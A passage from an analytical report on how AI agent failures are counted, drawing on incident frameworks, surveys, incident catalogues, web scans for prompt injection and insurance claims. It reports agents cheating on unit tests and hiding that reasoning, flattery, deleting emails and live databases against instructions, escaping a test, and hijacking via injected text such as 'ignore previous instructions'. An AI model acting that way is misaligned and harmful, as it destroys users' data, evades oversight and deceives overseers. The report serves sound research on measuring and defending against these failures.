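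*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records an investigator needs. Its approach draws on aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. The immediate cause is a cognitive error, meaning that the agent failed to observe something, misunderstood it, decided badly or carried out the action wrongly. The earlier causes are contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and system factors (training, standing instructions and the software around the model). An incident can have causes of every type. In a prompt injection, for instance, the malicious web page is a contextual factor and weak input filtering is a system factor.

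To test these explanations, Ezell and colleagues call for activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools. Their causes don't correspond one to one to the four kinds of failure, but the same records can separate them:

| Kind of failure | Records that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Every instruction in the text the model received before it acted, and the tool results to compare with its final report |
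| Hijacking | The full text of what the agent read, with the origin of each piece |
| Exceeding intent | The request, any approval and the user's later reaction |
| Ordinary error | What the agent could have found out about its surroundings, and the eventual damage |

The log must hold the text as the model received it at each step, because an agent that condenses its history can lose an instruction that the user still sees. The hardest failure to establish is an agent exceeding what the user intended, since no log records what a user wanted but did not write down. The best substitute is often the user's reaction afterwards, such as restoring files or complaining.

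Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. In one test of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the unit tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide it, so a harmless chain of thought does not rule out cheating.

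Deployers cannot discover the causes of some failures. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined badly. A company using the model could have logged every symptom without learning anything more about the cause.

### Twenty-two failures that nobody noticed

Logs help only if a person or a working alarm monitors them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies what happens when neither does, in Wu's own AI personal assistant, which has run on one Mac since March 2026. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, draws on eight model providers and sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord. By June it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

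Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu collected 22 failures that had gone on while every automated indicator looked healthy, and wrote a full review of each:

| What went wrong | Incidents | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or messaging app behaved unexpectedly | 1 | Hours to weeks |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | Days |
| An error message got lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | Hours to days |
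| The system presented false content as real | 4 | Hours to days |
| A step never happened, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | Hours to 60 days |

Wu gives the range as 13 hours to 60 days, although one of the failures Wu describes is a nine-hour outage. In the 60-day case, macOS had been blocking a backup from running. The problem took weeks to diagnose because macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal.

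The 13-hour case is a clear example of an ordinary error by an agent. After finishing a task, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. It used the file as a scratchpad, but the surrounding software treated any text there as a signal to begin routine status checks. From then on, the model answered every user message with a status code, which the messaging gateway removed before delivery. Each component was working as designed, but users got no replies.

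A more worrying case began when a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail. A script saved the error messages where research notes should have been, and a second model was asked to find themes in them. That model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the system delivered it as a normal daily digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". The category of false content is a little mixed, because in one of its four cases a simple backup script produced the false text after the model call had failed.

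People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing that something seemed off. Automated tests found almost none, partly because failures they caught at once never entered the collection. Still, reading the output for half an hour each week continued to find more than the automated checks did. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place before each incident could have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two.

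A company's report of no failures is evidence of safety only if someone has shown that its monitoring can detect failures. Wu found that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass anyway.

The study can't be used to calculate a failure rate because Wu does not count sessions. It includes only incidents that were eventually noticed, so the longest delays may be missing. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without outside reviewers and wrote the paper together. Most of the 22 incidents were ordinary faults in the software around the models. A bank with an operations team might catch many of these sooner, or might miss other kinds of failure. Wu claims that the mechanisms will recur elsewhere, but does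 not claim that they will be as frequent.

A single system can still show how long failures can last. If failures can take two months to surface, a quarter's incident count will be too low on the day the quarter ends. Wu therefore suggests that the reports proposed by Ezell and colleagues also record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

### Larger samples of agent systems

Researchers with larger samples have mostly had to study something other than live use. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems packaged as containers, bundles of software that a hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. Of these systems, 265 needed to keep conversations, memories or paused work (including actions waiting for a person's approval) between requests. Among those 265, 99 (37.4%) would lose them when the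 program restarted.

To test these predictions, Mastouri and colleagues triggered restarts, shutdowns and similar events on 12 of the systems. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred, and there were no failures in the seven cases where they had predicted none. They also identified 87 systems that act on the outside world and resume or retry interrupted work. Such a system might send the same email twice or charge a card twice, but it is impossible to tell from the code alone whether it would.

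The study's 37.4% is a share of systems, and most of what it counts is hazards. Nobody knows how often these 433 systems restart, how many people use them or what they lost. The figure is therefore a good guide to what a deployer should check, but not to how often agents fail in use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers often have no consensus on how to gauge how often single agents fail.

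### Three surveys of companies

Surveys cover far more companies than any study of logs. Three surveys from 2026 produced widely quotable figures, but each sponsor sells something that worried respondents might buy.

| | IRONSCALES | RSA | Sinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 501 US IT and security leaders | 2,551 security and technology leaders, nine countries | 2,527 decision-makers, ten countries |
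| Employees per company | 1,000 to 10,000 | At least 2,500 | At least 1,000 |
| Sponsor's business | Email security | Identity security | Customer communications |
| Survey dates | 9–17 September | 17 September–17 October | January |
| Event | An agent acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content | An agent led to a security incident | The company rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent |
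| Period | Past 12 months | Ever | No limit given |
| Share reporting it | 77% (57% had a confirmed case) | 40.7% | 74% of those with a live agent |

IRONSCALES's 77% depends on a very broad definition of an incident. Its chief executive, Eyal Benishti, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, that an AI tool summarising a phishing email would count, even if nobody acted on the summary. Summarising or acting on a malicious email was the most common type of incident, reported by 42% of the 384 companies that had one. More serious incidents were less common. Hinton calculated that about one in four of all respondents reported exposed sensitive information, and about one in four a wrongly triggered payment, ticket or system change, including suspected cases. IRONSCALES has no data on financial losses.

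RSA did not define its terms. Its chief executive, Greg Nelson, told Hinton (2026, *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*) that some respondents may have counted misuse of a chatbot as an incident, and that RSA doesn't read the 40.7% as proof of agents acting on their own. The figure could include an employee who pasted secrets into a chatbot as well as an agent that wiped a server.

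Sinch asked about rollbacks, which are decisions made by the company. A cautious company may withdraw an agent after a near miss, while another may leave one running after real harm. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the respondents came from an independent panel and were all responsible for their organisation's AI communications strategy. Sinch excluded organisations with no plans for such agents. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% had a live agent, so the 74% is a share of roughly 1,570 of the 2,527 respondents.

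Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) lists exposure of customer data as the leading cause "among those that reported a governance failure rollback", at 31%, followed by invented answers or brand risk at 22% and the inability to diagnose what went wrong at 16%. However, these appear to be shares of all companies with a live agent, because in Sinch's breakdown of the answers they add up to 99% with the 4% for other causes, the 24% who had no rollback and the 2% who did not know. If so, data exposure accounts for about 42% of rollbacks, and the inability to diagnose what went wrong for more than a fifth.

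Answers also vary by respondent. Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders, 77% against 69%. The spread is wider by country and region, with Sinch reporting 90% for France and 63% for North America. French agents may be worse, but French and North American respondents may also differ in what they count as a rollback, or in how readily they admit to one.

These three results can't be averaged, because the mean of 77%, 40.7% and 74%, which is 64%, wouldn't describe any particular event, period or group of companies. They also can't be added, because a malicious email that tricked an agent into exposing customer data might be counted in all three surveys. If the agent had only summarised the same email, without causing harm, that would count only in the IRONSCALES survey.

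### What one yes per company reveals

All three surveys record whether a company has had at least one event, but not how many sessions its agents ran.

If each session fails with probability *p* and a company runs *n* sessions, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

Setting this equal to RSA's 40.7% gives *np* ≈ 0.52, or about one incident for every two companies. The implied rate per session depends entirely on *n*:

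| Sessions per company (invented) | Implied incident rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 sessions |
| 100,000 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 19 million |

This assumes that companies are alike, that sessions are independent and that somebody noticed every incident. Relaxing those assumptions would widen the range further.

RSA's breakdown by fleet size shows how misleading the company-level figure can be, because the ranking of small and large fleets reverses when incidents are counted per agent. Among organisations with fewer than 100 agents, 19% reported an incident, compared with 65% of those with more than 10,000. By the same formula, these shares correspond to about 0.21 and 1.05 incidents per organisation. The large fleets therefore had about five times as many incidents from at least a hundred times as many agents, so their rate per agent was at least twenty times lower. That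 may not mean their agents are safer, because they may be less active or more recent, or their owners may notice fewer incidents.

A yes-or-no question is also a poor way to track a trend. If companies ran ten times as many sessions with equally safe agents, RSA's 40.7% would rise to more than 99%. It could then barely rise further, even if the agents became much less safe.

### Why confident companies report more incidents

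Among leaders who told RSA they were extremely confident they could find every agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a similar pattern in a survey by FusionAuth, which sells login software. Sinch found a smaller gap in the same direction, as 81% of companies that called their guardrails fully mature had rollbacks, compared with 74% overall. Confidence made little difference in Sinch's results, where the rate was 75% among those who described themselves as somewhat or very confident.

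Sinch attributes the higher rate to better detection. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* quotes Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, as saying that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". This is plausible, and a small difference in detection would be enough to explain Sinch's figures. If all companies have the same average number of failures and differ only in how many they notice, the formula above gives 1.66 noticed failures per company for an 81% rate and 1.35 for a 74% rate. Companies with mature guardrails would therefore need to notice only about 23% more failures than the average company.

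Morris has also argued, in Sinch's overview, that governance can't be the fix, because if it were, the most mature teams would roll back less. The two arguments conflict, because if mature companies notice more of their failures, their rollback rate doesn't show whether governance reduces failures. For example, guardrails might halve a company's failures from four to two while raising the share it notices from 30% to 80%. The average number noticed would then rise from 1.2 to 1.6, and the share of companies noticing at least one would rise from 70% to 80%. Sinch's figures are therefore consistent with guardrails working well.

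Better detection would have to account for a larger gap in RSA's survey. If companies had equal numbers of failures, the most confident would have to notice 3.6 times as many as the least confident, for example 72% of them against 20%. Another RSA result also fits this explanation badly. Organisations that need more than a week to cut off a compromised agent reported an incident rate of 70%, compared with 22% for those that can do it in under an hour. If well-run companies reported more incidents simply because they looked harder, one would expect the fast ones to report more.

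Hinton reports two explanations from RSA. Companies may believe they have control that they lack, or they may have had an incident, invested in security and become more confident. RSA asked about incidents at any time in the past but about confidence in the present, so the incidents may well have come first, which fits the second explanation. Similarly, some of the companies with mature guardrails in Sinch's data may have built them because of a rollback.

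The number of agents could also account for part of the gap. Companies with many agents have more chances of an incident, and perhaps also bigger security teams and more confidence. RSA saw this effect in a different comparison, where 26% of organisations with an agent incident reported losses above $10 million from incidents of all kinds, against 8% of those without one. Adjusting for the number of agents narrowed the gap to about 21% against 9%.

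Finally, some respondents may report more incidents of every kind. Nelson saw a sign of this among financial firms, where 92% of those with an agent incident also reported attempted payment fraud, compared with 37% of the others. The difference could reflect better monitoring, more attacks or a looser idea of what counts as an incident.

The evidence favours detection as at least part of the answer for Sinch, and leaves RSA's gap open. Data that deployers could collect would separate the explanations:

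| Explanation for confident companies' higher rate | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Better detection | They catch more staged failures, and outside reviewers find no more failures per session in their logs |
| Misplaced confidence | They catch no more staged failures than others, and outsiders often discover their incidents first |
| Confidence gained after an incident | Most of their incidents predate the rise in confidence |
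| More agents | The gap shrinks or disappears among companies with similar numbers of sessions |

The most direct test would be for an auditor to plant the same ten mistakes in each company's systems, such as a refund to the wrong test account, and count how many the company finds within a month. Reviewing a random sample of real sessions would then show whether the companies' agents also fail at different rates. Recording dates would take less work, and a follow-up survey could ask about confidence one year and incidents the next.

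A better questionnaire would help even without an audit. It could ask how many sessions a company's agents ran last quarter, how many of those sessions someone reviewed, how many failures the review found under a fixed definition, and who discovered each one and when. Careful answers from fifty companies would be more useful for estimating a failure rate than another 2,500 yes-or-no answers.

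## Public incident catalogues and security reports

Unlike surveys, public catalogues describe individual events, often in detail, but nobody knows how much agent activity produced those events or how many similar ones stayed private.

### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database, which has an entry on the Replit deletion, collects reports from experts and members of the public, and its editors also search for cases themselves. The editors group reports about the same event under a numbered incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. A large cluster comes from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research and don't measure how often harm occurred.

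Only 11 of the 148 belong to the group for agents and cybersecurity, and that group includes both agent failures and crimes committed with AI. In one case, OpenClaw, a personal agent, reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta who kept telling it to stop. In another, a criminal reportedly used a language model to run a ransomware attack on a company's database. A deployer can learn little from the second case about how often its own agents will fail.

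The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly the whole process. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary and determines whether the event is already in the monitor.

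The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is broad, but it includes many entries that no company would call an agent failure. It contained about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026. Recent hazards included a bank chief's warning about job cuts and a public argument over whether AI might crash the price of Bitcoin. One entry combined a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped an internal test with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The monitor can also count a long-running story more than once, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

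A third catalogue, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, takes all its events from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how a language model reclassifies the database's entries, about 1,600 so far, by cause, type of risk and severity. A trend that appears in both the tracker and the database is therefore a single piece of evidence.

Severity is particularly hard to classify. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is encouraging for the tracker, but the reviewers' own agreement was low. A chart of severe incidents over time therefore depends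 heavily on who or what rated them.

### Why the yearly counts rise

Anyone can count the AI Incident Database's entries by year, and several groups have done so. The MIT tracker has its own totals. RockCyber quotes totals from Stanford University's annual AI Index report, and TechRound quotes a count by the news site Cybernews.

| Who counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker | 179 | 307 | 453 |
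| AI Index | about 149 | 233 | 362 |
| Cybernews | – | – | 346 |

All three rows use the same database, yet their totals for 2025 differ by more than 100. Part of the difference probably comes from when each count was made, because the editors keep adding old events. At least 37 of the 148 incidents Atherton describes are dated 2025, and one, a wrongful arrest in Maryland, is dated 2021. A count made in January 2026 would have missed those 37. For the same reason, the count for the most recent year in any such chart is likely to be too low.

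The rows do all show that the number of entries grew by about half from 2024 to 2025. Under the earlier equation, that growth could come from more exposure, a higher failure rate, better detection or more reporting, and the catalogue has no data on any of the four. The catalogue also contains little information about agents in particular. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share linked to fraud and scams has risen every year since 2021.

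The tracker attributes a falling share of incidents to a lack of capability or robustness, the label it gives the Replit deletion, but this doesn't show that such failures are becoming rarer. If their share fell from 30% to 20% while the yearly total rose from 179 to 453, their number would still rise from about 54 to 91.

The OECD reports on the front page of its monitor that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This fall does not necessarily mean that agents are safer, because more coverage of AI share prices would also lower the share. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, treats the same data more cautiously, as a record of which risks receive more or less coverage over time.

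### The Agent Incident Registry

The general catalogues rarely record what an agent was allowed to do, what triggered it or whether anybody was harmed. The registry that Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026 has fields for these details. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, software vulnerability advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a working link and a quotation that established the event, and they excluded another 52 leads without this support from the statistics.

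The registry separates how an event became public from whether it harmed anyone:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

In a responsible disclosure, someone who finds a weakness reports it to the vendor so that the vendor can fix it. These reports are the largest group in the registry, and almost none involve a victim. The overall 38% therefore depends mainly on how many disclosures and demonstrations the registry contains. If researchers had published twice as many of both, with the same few victims, the share would have fallen to about 25% even though deployers faced the same danger.

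EchoLeak, a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data, is a typical demonstrated vulnerability. The victim only had to ask Copilot for something, and Copilot retrieved the email while answering. This proved that an attack was possible against a widely used commercial product, which is useful to anyone deciding what an office assistant should be able to read, but it doesn't show how often anyone tried the attack. The lack of documented harm also doesn't establish that there was none, because a victim who clicked on nothing might never have noticed a leak.

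A few demonstrations did affect real people. In one, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part. Kumar and colleagues count that as real harm, so they judge harm by an attack's consequences rather than by who carried it out.

The agent acted in 124 of the 184 harmful records. In most of the other 60, either a person acted on what an AI system had told them or the AI system was the target. The 336 records in which a generative AI system acted are a better starting point for counting harmful actions by agents, and 81 of them (24%) involved real harm.

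### A misleading pattern in autonomy

Among those 336 records, the share with real harm rises with the agent's autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Because these are shares of records rather than of all deployments, they don't show that an autonomous agent is about seven times as likely to do damage.

The detailed counts that Kumar and colleagues provide suggest another explanation. The third column below adds up the real attacks and the failures without an attacker, leaving out disclosures and demonstrations:

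| Autonomy | Records | From real attacks or accidents | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns are almost the same. Most records about assistants are weaknesses researchers found, while most records about fully autonomous systems are failures that had already happened. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, how the event became public) varies with the supposed cause and produces the apparent effect.

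Most of the pattern disappears when records with the same route to publication are compared. Among real attacks and accidents, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems. Among disclosures and demonstrations, it occurred in 1 of 76 and 2 of 26. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of routes to publication, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table. They caution that the group of agents that ask for approval is too small for a precise adjustment.

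Greater autonomy may still be dangerous, because an unsupervised agent has more chances to do damage before anyone steps in. Testing this would require knowing how many sessions ran at each level of autonomy, and no public catalogue includes that data.

### How much depends on a few sources

The 24% share also depends on who publishes. The registry's largest source, an independent security researcher's website, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without them and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues present these figures as a check on how fragile the share is, not as better estimates of it.

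The same dependence makes it risky to compare vendors. A company that invites researchers to test its products and publishes what they find will have more records than a rival that does neither. The registry is also a poor guide to which safeguards work. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't state whether a safeguard held, and the press rarely reports failures that a safeguard prevented, such as a deletion blocked by a permission check.

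Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in making agents look dangerous. Some of their decisions went against that interest, such as recording EchoLeak as having caused no harm so far. But one person made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no independent measure of how reliable the labels are. A correction process outside the employer's control was planned but not yet running when they closed the dataset.

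### Checking the reports

Catalogues mostly repeat other people's reports. For their study of rebuilt incidents, Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026, against the most detailed source available. This source was usually a company's own account of what went wrong, a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory or a statement from the victim.

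| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

The basic events reported were nearly always real. Even if all seven unconfirmed reports were false, only nine of the 253 would be, and including those nine would inflate the count by less than 4%. That error is far smaller than the fiftyfold undercount in the earlier hypothetical example.

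The details were less reliable. Nearly a third of the reports needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of the model. A ranking of models by number of reported incidents could therefore be wrong even if every incident happened.

The check is limited because language models did the reading, with a person deciding the cases in which the models could not confirm a source. A report that matches a company's account is also only as accurate as that account. Replit and its customer, for instance, each had reasons to describe the deletion in a particular way. Still, of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for rebuilding, 29 rested on news coverage alone, fewer than one might expect.

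### Why overlap doesn't reveal what is missing

The Replit deletion appears in all five collections discussed so far, so adding up their totals would count it five times. It is tempting to put such overlaps to use. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Applied to two catalogues with *a* and *b* incidents, of which *m* appear in both, the formula is:

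*estimated total* = *a* × *b* / *m*

The formula assumes that an incident in one catalogue is no more likely than any other incident to be in the second. This is false for agent failures, because sensational cases will reach every catalogue and dull ones will probably reach none.

Suppose there were 1,000 failures in a year, 100 of them sensational, and each catalogue found 80% of the sensational ones and 2% of the rest, or 98 in total. About 64 incidents would appear in both. The formula would then give 98 × 98 / 64, or about 150 failures, less than a sixth of the true number. Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that their own 115 duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

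### Attempts to hijack agents

Security researchers can measure one part of the hijacking problem directly, because attackers have to leave their instructions where an agent will read them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such instructions. Most of the data came from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then reviewed the matches, because many came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real injections.

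In the Common Crawl data, 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, contained at least one injection. The injections are less varied than the total of 15,387 makes them look, since 54 templates account for 95% of them. One template, a request for the model to tell a story, appeared 1,463 times on only two sites.

Many of the injections had purposes other than theft. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, and about 3,000 to expose AI systems posing as human visitors. Around 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by presenting a page as the only trustworthy source on its subject. The most common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

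Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which let a model tell a hidden comment from the main text, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Combining the two results gives a rough idea of the risk from ordinary browsing. If an agent read pages at random and obeyed 1% of the injections it met, it would obey one per roughly 12 million pages. At 8%, it would obey one per 1.6 million. Many of those injections would only produce a strange answer.

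However, these figures are a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker, because agents do not read at random. A criminal who wants a company's invoices will send an email to the mailbox the company's agent reads, and no scan of the public web would find that email. A search for known phrases also misses instructions an attacker has encoded or worded in a new way.

Google ran a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search drew on an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month and covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Like the academic study, it looked for known patterns. Google then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. It found some pages with instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine. But in the passage quoted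 in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google judged that attack unlikely to succeed and attributed most of what it found to individuals running experiments or pranks.

Security vendors describe the same kind of evidence in more alarming terms. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote in March 2026 that attackers were actively weaponising prompt injection. Its main example is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount, which contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in real use.

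Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data, a category it rates as critical. It bases the rating on the action requested, so one of its examples, a hidden web page comment instructing AI systems to delete their database, would be critical even if no agent had ever read it. Unit 42 also published the percentages without the number of pages behind them, so outsiders cannot tell whether 14.2% means a dozen pages or thousands. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* gives a number, but its ten injections are also attempts. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

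### Attacks that worked

Evidence that an attack succeeded has to come from its victims. Atherton's list of incidents includes two attacks from May 2026. In one, somebody hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, reportedly to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. In the other, a user of X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Only the second would be included in a count of losses, although both were attacks.

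The Agent Incident Registry has 56 records of real attacks or attempts in which a generative AI system acted, and 44 of them involved real harm. Some of these may have worked through malicious add-ons or ordinary software flaws, so prompt injection probably accounts for fewer than 44 harmful hijackings. The success rate is as high as 79% because successful attacks get more publicity. An attack that emptied an account would probably appear in the registry, but millions of failed attempts could go unrecorded.

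The two most careful collections differ on whether attackers or accidents cause more of the reported harm. The registry lists 81 harmful actions by generative AI systems, of which 44 came from real attacks and 34 from failures without an attacker. Only 10 of the 72 harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected involved an attacker.

Their search methods probably account for much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues searched vulnerability advisories and reports on criminal groups, where attacks are common. Wang and colleagues began with searches for each area in which people use agents, and excluded anything reported before 2025. A company deciding whether to spend money on blocking injections or on limiting permissions could find support for either choice, depending on which collection it read.

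### Collections from public posts

News coverage favours large losses and well-known names. Developers also post complaints about agents in online forums and on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Some describe small accidents that no journalist would cover.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of Cyera, a data security company, combined such posts with the AI Incident Database, the OECD's data and the security press. They selected 344 cases relevant to businesses from 7,246 records dated September 2023 to May 2026. Of the selected cases, 188 had no outside attacker. Claude Opus 4.7 did much of the sorting, and the research team reviewed the results by hand.

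Some of the cases are serious and well documented. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a problem with its credentials in a test environment and then deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, so some data was permanently lost.

Other incidents are less clear. One GitHub user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, between two of the user's wallets. That went beyond what the user intended, but the post may be the only evidence, and the user apparently kept the money. Another user reported losing much of the contents of a Windows hard drive after leaving an agent alone for 40 minutes. The collection also includes stranded robotaxis, which are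 very different from office agents. In the Sears chatbot incident, a publicly accessible database exposed customer records, so the cause may have been a badly configured server rather than the agent's actions.

The totals are also unclear. Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 cases in one place as direct harm to organisations without an attacker, and in another as behaviour that involved companies' live systems. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the article does not explain the difference. It also lists three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000. They may be three events, but the identical sum suggests that one story might have circulated in several versions. Kumar and colleagues found that 115 of their 602 candidates were duplicates, so duplication is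 a common problem.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. If they are right, much of the rise reflects greater use of agents, and the risk per session could have stayed the same or fallen.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that promotes the company's own product for controlling agents. The PocketOS deletion is still real, but this commercial interest is a reason to trust the individual cases more than the totals. Halamish and Tokarev also argue that leaked secrets and excessive permissions are heavily underreported, because companies can fix them quietly or never notice them. The argument is convincing, even though it suits Cyera commercially.

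Public posts have their own bias, since programmers are more likely than accountants to describe agent failures on GitHub. The largest group in the collection is deletion and destruction of code, with 65 incidents, most of them involving coding agents. Several of the article's examples come from Claude Code's public page for reporting faults. An agent whose users complain to a private support desk could fail just as often and hardly appear in the collection.

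## Insurance claims

Insurance claims could in principle be some of the best evidence on agent failures. A company that files a claim usually has to prove what it says, unlike a developer who complains about an agent on GitHub, and the insurer has a financial reason to check what happened and what it cost. Insurers also know how many companies they cover, so they have a denominator that public catalogues lack. So far, however, claims contain few cases that anyone can identify as an agent's mistake, partly because of how losses become claims.

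### From loss to claim

A loss caused by an AI agent appears as AI-related in claims data only if someone at the company notices it and the company notifies the insurer. The loss also has to exceed the retention, which is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, and the policy has to cover that kind of event. Finally, the insurer has to investigate and record AI as a cause.

Suppose that companies notice 1,000 losses caused by agents in a year:

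| Filter (invented figures) | Share that passes | Losses left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed by the company | – | 1,000 |
| Above the retention | 40% | 400 |
| Covered and notified | 70% | 280 |
| Investigated and coded as AI | 25% | 70 |

Counting only the 70 AI claims would understate the noticed losses by a factor of 14. The insurers filed another 210 losses under other labels, such as "business interruption" or "staff mistake".

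The final count can also change while the agents stay the same. If insurers learned to recognise AI in half of the claims instead of a quarter, the count would double to 140. If new exclusions also halved the share of losses that were covered and notified, it would fall back to 70.

The retention filters out losses that build up slowly as well as small ones. An agent that overpays suppliers by $40 a hundred times a week costs its company about $208,000 a year, but no single overpayment comes near a typical retention. Well-known failures can also fall below the retention. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, but he recovered it within about a day, so that loss would probably never have become a claim.

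Some insurers hear about smaller events. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) states that 64% of the claims this cyber insurer closed in 2025 ended with no out-of-pocket loss for the policyholder. Its customers apparently report some events even when they don't end up paying their retention. An insurer that helps from the first hour of an incident will therefore know more about small failures and near misses than one that only pays claims.

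### Claims per policy-year

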